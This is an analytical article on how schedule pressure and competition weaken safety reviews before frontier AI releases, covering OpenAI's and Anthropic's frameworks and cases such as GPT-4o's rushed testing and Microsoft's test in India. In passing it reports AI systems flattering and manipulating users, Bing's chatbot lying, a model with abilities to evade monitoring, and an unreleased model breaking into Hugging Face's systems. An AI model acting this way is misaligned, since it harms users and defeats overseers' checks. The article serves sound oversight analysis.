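# Schedule pressure and safety reviews in frontier AI release decisions

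## How an AI developer decides whether to release a model

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public. They worry that it could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, or do such harm without being asked. Several of them publish a frontier safety framework, a set of rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. These rules set up a release gate, a review that a model must pass before release, with explicit power to block the release. At the gate, someone makes a go/no-go decision to proceed, hold or stop.

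Most safety reviewers work for the company that wants to release the model, and there is often already a planned release date. Schedule pressure is the pressure this date puts on the review, whether it is a fixed deadline or comes from the wish to release before a rival. How well a review withstands that pressure depends a good deal on procedure, meaning who writes the report, who reads it, and who is free to disregard it. OpenAI has documented its procedure in some detail, so a release under its rules is a convenient place to start.

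### One release, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of rules the company first issued in December 2023. It covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harms: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model speeding up AI research itself). Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which the company must have stronger safeguards. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a threat with no ready precedent, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

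Before any testing, OpenAI has to decide whether its rules apply. They cover every frontier model it plans to offer outside the company, major new agents (systems that act through tools over many steps), significant changes to how people can use an existing model, and small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, decides doubtful cases.

OpenAI then runs automated tests on the covered model. To measure the most that it can do, testers use its strongest settings and a version that hardly ever refuses. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company chose in advance as a sign of danger. One of the tests for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, consisted of 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. Human experts had averaged 22.1 percent, and OpenAI used a threshold of 31 percent, roughly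 the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published at launch, gives Astra's score as 55.78 percent. A pre-committed criterion is a pass or stop condition written down before the evidence arrives. An indicative threshold is a modest example, because crossing it only prompts a judgement.

The advisory group receives the scores in a Capabilities Report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for slower and deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. Adding up scores would rarely be enough to decide this. Astra scored above the mark on three of its four biology tests for the High threshold, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. It had taken the same precaution with its ChatGPT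 agent, without definitive evidence that the product needed High biological safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model that became Astra. By contrast, OpenAI reported that the advisory group had found no High capability in any category for o3 and o4-mini, the first models to launch under the 2025 rules.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff next check whether the safeguards work. They list the plausible ways the model could cause severe harm, match each to a safeguard, and decide how to measure that safeguard and what level it must reach. They consider malicious users separately from misaligned models, meaning models that take harmful actions nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's launch, reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick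 it into forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, engineers planted a tempting target beside a very hard hacking task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for the target in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the company did not give the refusal rate that would have held Astra back, which a reader would want in order to judge the release standard rather than the model.

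A second document, the Safeguards Report, contains the evidence on safeguards, its known limitations, and an estimate of the remaining risk. It resembles a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After reviewing both reports, the advisory group can recommend release, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more restricted launch. OpenAI asks the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

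The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and the group cannot, in the company's word, "filibuster". The group therefore has no kill right, which is the authority to hold or end a release without being overruled by the launching team. The board of directors comes closer to having one. Its Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. The committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. But the framework does not require the board to approve a launch beforehand.

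OpenAI wrote a later companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its rule appears firmer because it prohibits deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. However, it refers back to the 2025 rules for details of who decides, and under those rules the chief executive accepts the remaining risk. Unless the board steps in, the rule's strictness therefore depends on what the chief executive considers acceptable.

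OpenAI has committed to publishing three things when it launches a model: the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for the release. It may redact or summarise them. The commitment does not cover the advisory group's recommendation, though employees can ask for a summary of it.

The procedure is changing. Two weeks before the Astra launch, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it assessed Astra against the existing thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release.

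### Fixed dates and rivals

A fixed date might come from a conference, a contract or a promise to customers. Everyone knows it in advance, so reviewers can count backwards from it and start early. If they run out of time, the company can move the date, and it can roughly estimate the consequences.

A rival's progress is harder to plan around than a deadline. Nobody inside the company knows when the competitor will launch, so nobody can tell a reviewer what the company would lose by testing for two more weeks. The pressure also continues after the company launches its model, because the rival will respond with another. A deadline mainly shortens testing, but competition also gives people an argument for relaxing the safety standard, which is that holding a model back protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already on the market.

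OpenAI's rules include a version of that argument. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer. But the advisory group also considers other companies' releases when it decides, in an ordinary review, whether safeguards suffice. OpenAI does not have to announce anything when the group does this.

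The pace of releases affects safety reviews even when a developer faces no particular deadline or rival. OpenAI cited more frequent releases as a reason for relying on automated tests that suit a faster pace, with periodic in-depth studies to check them. That may well be sensible, but it means the pace of releases had shaped the review before any individual launch came up for decision.

### Four ways a gate weakens

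A company can keep its pre-release safety review but make it less protective by cutting the testing time, changing the criterion for passing, classifying a release as exempt, or overruling a negative finding.

Shortening a safety review mostly cuts the slow work. Automated tests still run overnight, but expert attacks and laboratory studies shrink or disappear, even though the finished report may have the same headings as before. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Astra had abilities that would help it evade monitoring. In the system card's section on this work, the institute also noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis and that it had not completed its tests of Astra acting as an agent. A launch date may not have caused the time limit, but limited time weakens the evidence whatever the cause.

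A criterion can change through a formal rewrite of the framework, a new threshold on one test, or a more lenient reading of the same scores. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but leadership decides on both the changes and the launches they govern. Small changes are the hardest to assess. For Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three biological design tests for the Critical threshold and added three that it considered more informative. The model did not reach Critical on any of the resulting four tests. OpenAI did publish the retired tests' results a final time, and replacing tests that are no longer useful is good practice. Still, outsiders can have trouble telling a better test from an easier one, particularly when the company introduces the new test and the new model in the same document.

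Even a strict safety review has no effect on a release that the developer classifies as outside its scope. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model derived from an already cleared one ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have risen significantly, and someone has to notice that reason. A 2026 incident shows the risk of applying safeguards too narrowly, though it involved a test rather than a release. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI monitored runs that it considered high-risk, but it was not monitoring this model because it had underestimated what the model could do, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). He did not blame a deadline, but a hurried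 company could make the same misjudgement more easily.

An override is a decision to proceed despite a reviewer's negative finding. OpenAI's rules allow this, since leadership may reject recommendations. Of the four ways to weaken a review, an override is the most likely to leave a record, because the company has committed to documenting its advisory group's decisions and reasoning. The other three need not cause any disagreement. Reviewers who are given a week instead of a month, or a narrower question, may approve the release in good faith. A company could therefore have a weak review process even if it had never overruled its reviewers.

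### False passes and false stops

At a release gate, a company can err by releasing a model it should have held (a false pass) or by holding one it should have released (a false stop). False stops also harm people. If a model is good at finding software flaws, for example, holding it keeps it from defenders who would have used it to repair their systems.

The effects of missing a release date are easier to see and measure than the harm that a delay prevents. The company knows the same day that it has missed the date, staff, investors and customers can see it too, and the finance team can estimate the loss. OpenAI wrote that its security work of August 2026 came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring required roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model use being monitored, but there is no corresponding figure for the attacks that the work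 prevented.

When a safety review wrongly passes a model, the mistake may take months to show, because the harm depends on a capable criminal or an unusual situation. Even after harm occurs, investigators may be unable to establish that it would not have happened without the model. If no harm occurs, the release looks like a good decision. Suppose a company releases ten models, each with an independent one-in-fifty chance of contributing to a disaster within a year. The chance that none does is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. Most such companies would therefore end the year with some confidence in their review, even though it had passed ten models that posed serious risks.

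False stops, in which a developer holds back a model that would have been harmless, are also hard to identify. Everyone can see the delay, but usually not whether it was needless, because no one can observe how an unreleased model would have behaved in public use. Executives quickly learn how waiting hurts the company but learn much less about whether it was worthwhile, so a company that adjusts its release standards in response to this feedback will tend to loosen them.

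Escalation of commitment is psychologists' term for continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Experimenters have studied it mainly with projects that lose money. A model launch is similar in some ways, because the executives who must judge bad news about the project also chose it, spent heavily on it and perhaps promised it in public. But unlike a failing project, a dangerous model may sell extremely well, with much of the danger falling on people outside the company. An executive who proceeds may therefore be judging the company's financial interest correctly. Advice to ignore past spending would do little in that case, because the temptation is future revenue. The research on escalation is much more relevant to how people treat unwelcome evidence than to what to do when the benefits and the harms go to different people.

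### What outsiders can see

These reviews are confidential, so the public learns about them from leaks and from the companies' own accounts, both of which are selective. People leak when something has gone wrong or when they have lost an argument, and companies publicise the times they were careful. For example, the public knows about the precautionary decisions on ChatGPT agent and Astra because OpenAI announced them.

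Even simple facts can remain in dispute, such as whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. The Next Web repeated this as fact, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the same site, included OpenAI's reply that the team still existed.

The larger gap in the evidence is successful reviews, which often leave nothing to report. For example, a tester finds a weakness, the engineers fix it, and the model launches a little later than hoped. Outsiders cannot count these cases, or the launches that a team quietly abandoned because it expected a refusal, so ten known failures could come from twenty reviews or from a thousand. The known cases are good evidence that a particular kind of failure happens, and sometimes of how it happens, but not of how often.

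## Releases that passed a weakened review, 2022 to 2025

Much of what the public knows about weakened release reviews concerns OpenAI, whose former employees have talked to reporters, signed an open letter and testified in court. This does not show that its reviews were worse than other developers'. In some cases staff complained about a launch date, but in others there is no sign of schedule pressure and the review failed for different reasons.

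### One week to test GPT-4o

In the summer of 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. It had its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework in May 2024 with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that handled sound and images as well as text.

Two months after the launch, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the tests. Three people, who remained anonymous for fear of retaliation, told the paper that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through the new procedure to meet a date OpenAI's leaders had set. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

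OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held rejected the criticism, saying the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it.

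Both sides therefore agree that the testing was short. Fortune (2024), citing its own sources, put it at nine days, a difference that hardly matters. They disagree about whether it was long enough, and outsiders can't easily settle that, because a team can finish every test on its list and still have no time to follow up a strange result.

The preparedness team had anticipated the problem. In April its representative and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team began rehearsing a few weeks before the launch so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It arranged for human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have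 limited time to analyse the results.

The fallback plan deserves more credit than it has had, because it made refusing approval much easier. A reviewer with bad news could have asked executives to launch with the older version instead of cancelling, so the company was less likely to ignore a bad result. But the plan applied only if the tests found something alarming. It did nothing to make problems easier to find, and a shorter test is less likely to find them.

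The rehearsals suggest why time was short. The team was waiting for the finished model while the launch date stayed fixed, so any delay in building the model would have reduced the time for testing it. Rehearsing can recover some of that time, since evaluators can start as soon as the model is ready, but it helps an advisory group much less because its members still have to read the results and think about them.

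The fixed date is a better reason for concern than the party. Companies plan events in advance, and OpenAI could easily have called off a party.

None of this shows that OpenAI should have withheld the model. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody in the Post's article described a dangerous ability that the tests had missed. Many were dismayed that the company had treated its new rules as an afterthought the first time they mattered. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He left before GPT-4o launched, so he was presumably referring to earlier products.

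Held said that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time for the process in future.

### From six months to a few days

Nine months later, the Financial Times's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI had instead shortened its testing. Its sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models externally, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). They said they had been given days to evaluate new models, and some of those testing o3, then about to launch, had less than a week. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One person testing o3 said that the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important.

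The sources blamed competition. TechBriefly mentions the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* lists Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also defended its testing by citing automated tools and tests on nearly final versions of its models.

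METR, which evaluates models for OpenAI and other developers, wrote that it had "relatively little time" with o3, and less than it had with the earlier model o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. The anonymous testers who made a similar complaint may have a grievance, or may have seen only a small part of the work, but METR's named account makes it hard to doubt that at least some testing got shorter. The explanation for the shorter testing is less certain, because it rests on the testers' view of executives' motives.

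The comparison with GPT-4 also needs care, because few people understood that model's abilities and the experts testing it had to work out what to look for as they went. OpenAI had engaged about 50 academics and other experts to probe it over six months, according to the Financial Times's *OpenAI's red team* (2023). This work is called red teaming, which means attacking a system to discover how it fails. One of the experts, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. He also connected it to outside sources such as scientific papers.

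By 2025 OpenAI had a written list of dangers and a set of tests for them that it could start on the first day, so a week of testing could cover ground that had taken much longer in 2022. However, some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities surfaced only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, which summarized the Financial Times report. A one-week test of the same kind would have ended long before then, which is a reason not to rely on short tests.

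A made-up example gives a rough idea of how much testing time matters. A model has a single dangerous flaw, and testers have the same chance of finding it each day until they do, which takes 60 days on average. The chance that they find it within T days is then 1 − exp(−T/60). In the last column of the table, better methods cut the average to 6 days.

| Days of testing | Chance of finding the flaw, 60-day average | Chance of finding the flaw, 6-day average |
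|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11% | 69% |
| 14 | 21% | 90% |
| 60 | 63% | over 99% |
| 180 | 95% | over 99% |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not an estimate for any real model, because one discovery after two months cannot establish an average of 60 days and real testers don't search at a constant rate. Still, the example shows that the first weeks of testing add the most to the chance of finding the flaw. A second week raises that chance by about 10 percentage points, whereas an extra week after six months raises it by about half a point. It is therefore consistent to consider one week of testing reckless without believing that every model needs six months.

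The last column represents OpenAI's side of the argument. A tester's chance of success depends on the speed of the search as well as its length, and both automation and people working in parallel can greatly increase that speed. Nine testers searching independently for a week do about as much as one searching for two months. OpenAI would have needed to search about 26 times as fast to match six months of the old search in a week, which is not absurd for a task that software can do overnight.

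Automation and extra testers speed up the search for some flaws more than others. An automated test will not find a danger that its designer never thought of, however many times it is run. Nine testers who all try the same tricks are hardly better than one. A laboratory study may need three weeks for the experiments alone, regardless of how many people are available. A hurried review could therefore be excellent on familiar dangers and poor on new ones, and the total number of completed tests would not show the difference.

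Developers can also gain time by starting tests earlier, without delaying the launch. OpenAI has described giving outside evaluators early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during its development, and versions with fewer safeguards. But the Financial Times's sources had complained about this practice, saying that OpenAI evaluated less advanced versions than it released and sometimes cited an earlier model's results instead of testing the new one. Early tests are useful for dangers that later training doesn't affect. If the last stage of training changes how the model behaves, someone has to test it again close to the launch.

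Sherwood News interviewed a number of OpenAI's red teamers in 2024, before the o3 launch, and most of them thought the process was robust and well designed. TechBriefly and City AM mention no dangerous ability that the shorter o3 tests missed. There is good evidence that testers had less time, and reason to think they could find less as a result, but there is no known case of a model passing a review it should have failed.

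### The update that flattered its users

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), of what its reviewers had noticed and why it launched the update anyway. According to that account, the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, particularly for people who were emotionally dependent on the chatbot or had poor mental health.

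The fault came from the last stage of training, in which OpenAI scores the model's responses with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so the new signal probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

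Before launching an update, the company ran automated tests of its abilities and personality, checked it for harmful answers, and had experienced staff talk to it at length. It then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the existing model. For this update, the automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

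The testers' concerns were partly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company also measured hallucination (making up facts) and deception, but used those results more to track overall progress than to block a release.

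OpenAI launched the update because the numbers were encouraging, despite its testers' vague unease, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". In substance, it overrode the testers, although they had reported an impression rather than a formal negative finding, and the rules gave them no power to hold the update.

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they appeared, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then took that approval as a sign that the training had worked. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in such a test because of the flattery, and collecting more votes would have made the result more precise but no better at detecting the problem. The expert testers were a more independent check, since they judged the model against the company's written principles for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

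OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company that runs a model on its own computers can fairly easily replace a version that should not have passed review, though it cannot undo what people have already done on the model's advice. Replacing it would not help if users had already extracted instructions for a weapon or downloaded the model.

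No deadline is documented in this case, and it should not count as an example of schedule pressure. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a date it had to meet or a rival it wanted to beat, and describes the update as one of a series, after five major ones since the previous May. The reasons OpenAI gave are sufficient to explain the decision. Rushed testing had been reported earlier that month, and a company might prefer to admit to a mistake of judgement than to haste, but neither point shows that schedule pressure affected this release. The case shows how favourable measurements can outweigh the judgement of experienced people.

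The testers may look wiser in hindsight than they were. OpenAI did not report how often its experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Their unease should have stopped this launch if they hardly ever felt it, but it meant little if they felt it about every second update. Anyone proposing to give such impressions more weight needs to know how common they were, because a rule that holds every release someone dislikes will block many that would have turned out well.

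OpenAI still changed its launch rules. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes offer a new version to volunteers first. It also wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

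OpenAI's promise to block releases based on testers' impressions commits it to a criterion in advance, but a loose one. The company did not say how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides whether their objection is serious enough. Given the same evidence again, the same executives could still decide that "slightly off" was not enough to block a release. The trial with volunteers may be the more useful change, since it gives the company an easy way to investigate testers' unease before everyone has the model.

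### Microsoft's test in India

The expert testers saw the GPT-4o update before the public did. But in late 2022, according to several former OpenAI insiders, Microsoft gave users in India access to a version of GPT-4 before the responsible safety board had reviewed it.

Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and used OpenAI's models in products such as the Bing search engine. The two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft later said the companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and had defined capability levels that would trigger a review. Reviews were to take place before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which would ordinarily include adding it to a product like Bing. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had been through the process.

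Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, gave a less flattering account in a June 2024 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald. He said that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He said people had told him that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

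Microsoft disputed this at the time. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* had already reported that a complaint about "rude" replies from a chatbot called "Sidney" appeared on Microsoft's support site on 23 November 2022. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* had reported that Microsoft confirmed testing the chatbot in India. Microsoft described Sydney (the usual spelling) as an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models", which it had been testing for more than a year. That fits Shaw's denial, but it doesn't rule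 out Kokotajlo's account, since a company can keep a code name while replacing the model behind it.

Later evidence has favoured Kokotajlo's account. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's team preparing for very advanced AI, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts, which also describes a GPT-4 test in India without the joint committee's approval. These accounts may come from the same few people, so they are weaker evidence than independent confirmations would be. Even so, it now seems more likely than not that the test used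 GPT-4 and went ahead without approval.

Campbell said the model itself posed no huge risk, but the company needed to set strong precedents while that was still true. One could answer that small tests are a good way to find problems, and that a board that insists on a full review first may leave everyone knowing less. The Indian test did produce useful information, since at least one user complained of rude answers more than two months before Bing's chatbot launched in February 2023.

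A test only helps a review if its results can still change the decision. OpenAI warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing too early, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by TechYes, and Microsoft went ahead. Within days of the launch, users found that the chatbot could insult them, lie and sulk, and Microsoft quickly restricted it. If Kokotajlo is right, the safety board had also heard about strange behaviour by then and let the release continue. Microsoft would still have had the benefits of testing on real users if the board had quickly reviewed the limited test and required to see its results before any wider launch.

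The warning to Microsoft suggests that the company was in a hurry to launch Bing's chatbot, but none of these accounts attributes the Indian test to a deadline. The test is evidence of how a release gate can weaken through its scope. One company had built the model, another was offering it to users, and apparently nobody had made sure that a limited test counted as a deployment.

### Disputes over what the board had approved

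OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the Deployment Safety Board had done. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, chief executive Sam Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors about the test in India, which TechCrunch describes as one of the red flags that led them to dismiss him in November 2023. He returned within days, after employees and Microsoft supported him.

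A similar dispute arose over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. In a message that Murati reportedly kept, Altman indicated that OpenAI's legal team did not think the model needed to go before the joint board. The company's lead counsel contradicted him, according to Windows Central. In May 2026, Murati described what appears to be the same episode under oath. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

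Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported this as testimony that Altman had lied. That slightly overstates the exchange, because a person can be wrong about legal advice without lying, although Murati evidently didn't think the mistake was innocent. She now runs a competing AI company, and Musk, who brought the case, owns another. Harrison Dupré's article includes no reply from Altman. But Murati was testifying under threat of perjury, and her account agrees with the message. Her testimony concerns what Altman told her about the review and does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo was released to the public without one.

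The dispute raised a legitimate question about whether a board that has approved one model must also review a faster or cheaper version. Requiring a full review each time would use up reviewers' attention on trivial changes, so there is a case for exemptions like the one in OpenAI's 2025 rules. But the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users also modified a model already in use, and OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle. If the person who decides which changes are trivial also wants the launch, the exemption can become an easy way to avoid review.

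Tasha McCauley, who was a director when the board dismissed Altman, told the court that the directors could not trust the information they received enough to make informed decisions. They could remove the chief executive, but they depended heavily on him for the facts about individual safety reviews. The Deployment Safety Board could have sent its decisions directly to the directors, with a list of the models it had reviewed and those it had exempted. Toner would then have known immediately how many of the three enhancements it had approved.

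## Safety rules rewritten while rivals advanced

The disputes over GPT-4 Turbo and the test in India were about whether people had followed the rules. A developer can also rewrite its rules and then follow the new ones. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop development if its safeguards fell behind, citing competition as one reason. OpenAI had already given itself a narrower way to relax its requirements in response to a rival.

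### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a few months before OpenAI issued its own framework. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), for each. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment had unusually large consequences because it covered training as well as release. But Anthropic defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, so readers could not tell what safeguards it would need to build before continuing at higher levels.

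The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a changelog of the revisions in between. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the pause but changed how it would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. Staff now had to make a case that the model was still far enough from it, instead of running tests specified in advance. Anthropic also let six months of improvements to a model accumulate before a full reassessment, up from three, because the shorter cycle had left teams too little time to improve their tests. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help would now trigger further testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards.

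In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

The next change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Those safeguards include security against theft of the model. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly said it need not defend against were highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The change extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft. It also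 argued that insiders hardly affected the risk because few employees could steal the model.

The February 2026 version was a complete rewrite that dropped the unilateral pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists are similar for the less advanced dangers, and Anthropic expects to meet its industry-wide standard for models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. It doesn't make that prediction for the models it believes need the strongest safeguards, which are those that could help experts create far worse weapons or could automate AI research.

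### What replaced the pause

Anthropic replaced the pause mainly with disclosure. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding goals for security and other safeguards, and grade its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it must also publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the remaining risk. The earlier policy required Anthropic to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic can now also argue that its models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose, but it must then describe the competition in the report and get additional approval from its board and the trust that helps govern the company.

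Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a separate schedule from its model launches. If a new model is significantly more capable than those in the latest report, the company must publish a discussion of what has changed. The separate schedule means that launch dates put less pressure on the full report, but also that a model can reach the public before anyone has written the fullest account of its risks.

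Anthropic did keep two conditional commitments to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams:

- If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
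- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Both commitments require evidence that Anthropic may never have, and it acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell whether either situation applied. Neither commitment requires a delay in a close race with a single careless rival, or with one whose safeguards are secret, so uncertainty about competitors favours continuing.

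Semafor reported that a board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image tends to support the critics, because Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast knowing that he would want to change course once he heard the Sirens.

Anthropic kept revising. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was the fourth update since February.

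### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025, OpenAI instead kept its requirements but added the exception for a rival without comparable safeguards. The exception applies even if the rival has developed a High or Critical system but not yet released it. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only in the area of capability concerned. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

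These conditions limit when OpenAI can use the clause. It cannot act on a rumour about a competitor's plans, and a rival's careless release of a hacking tool would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons. The required public acknowledgement would also give outsiders a chance to dispute the facts.

The conditions about overall risk and about staying more protective than the rival are less reassuring. Once one dangerous system is freely available, a company can plausibly argue that almost any similar system adds little to the overall risk. Five companies could each be right about this and together still add a great deal of risk, since five products reach more people and offer more chances for safeguards to fail. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival only obliges a company to have slightly stronger safeguards than whichever developer triggered the clause, and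 that developer's safeguards may be very weak.

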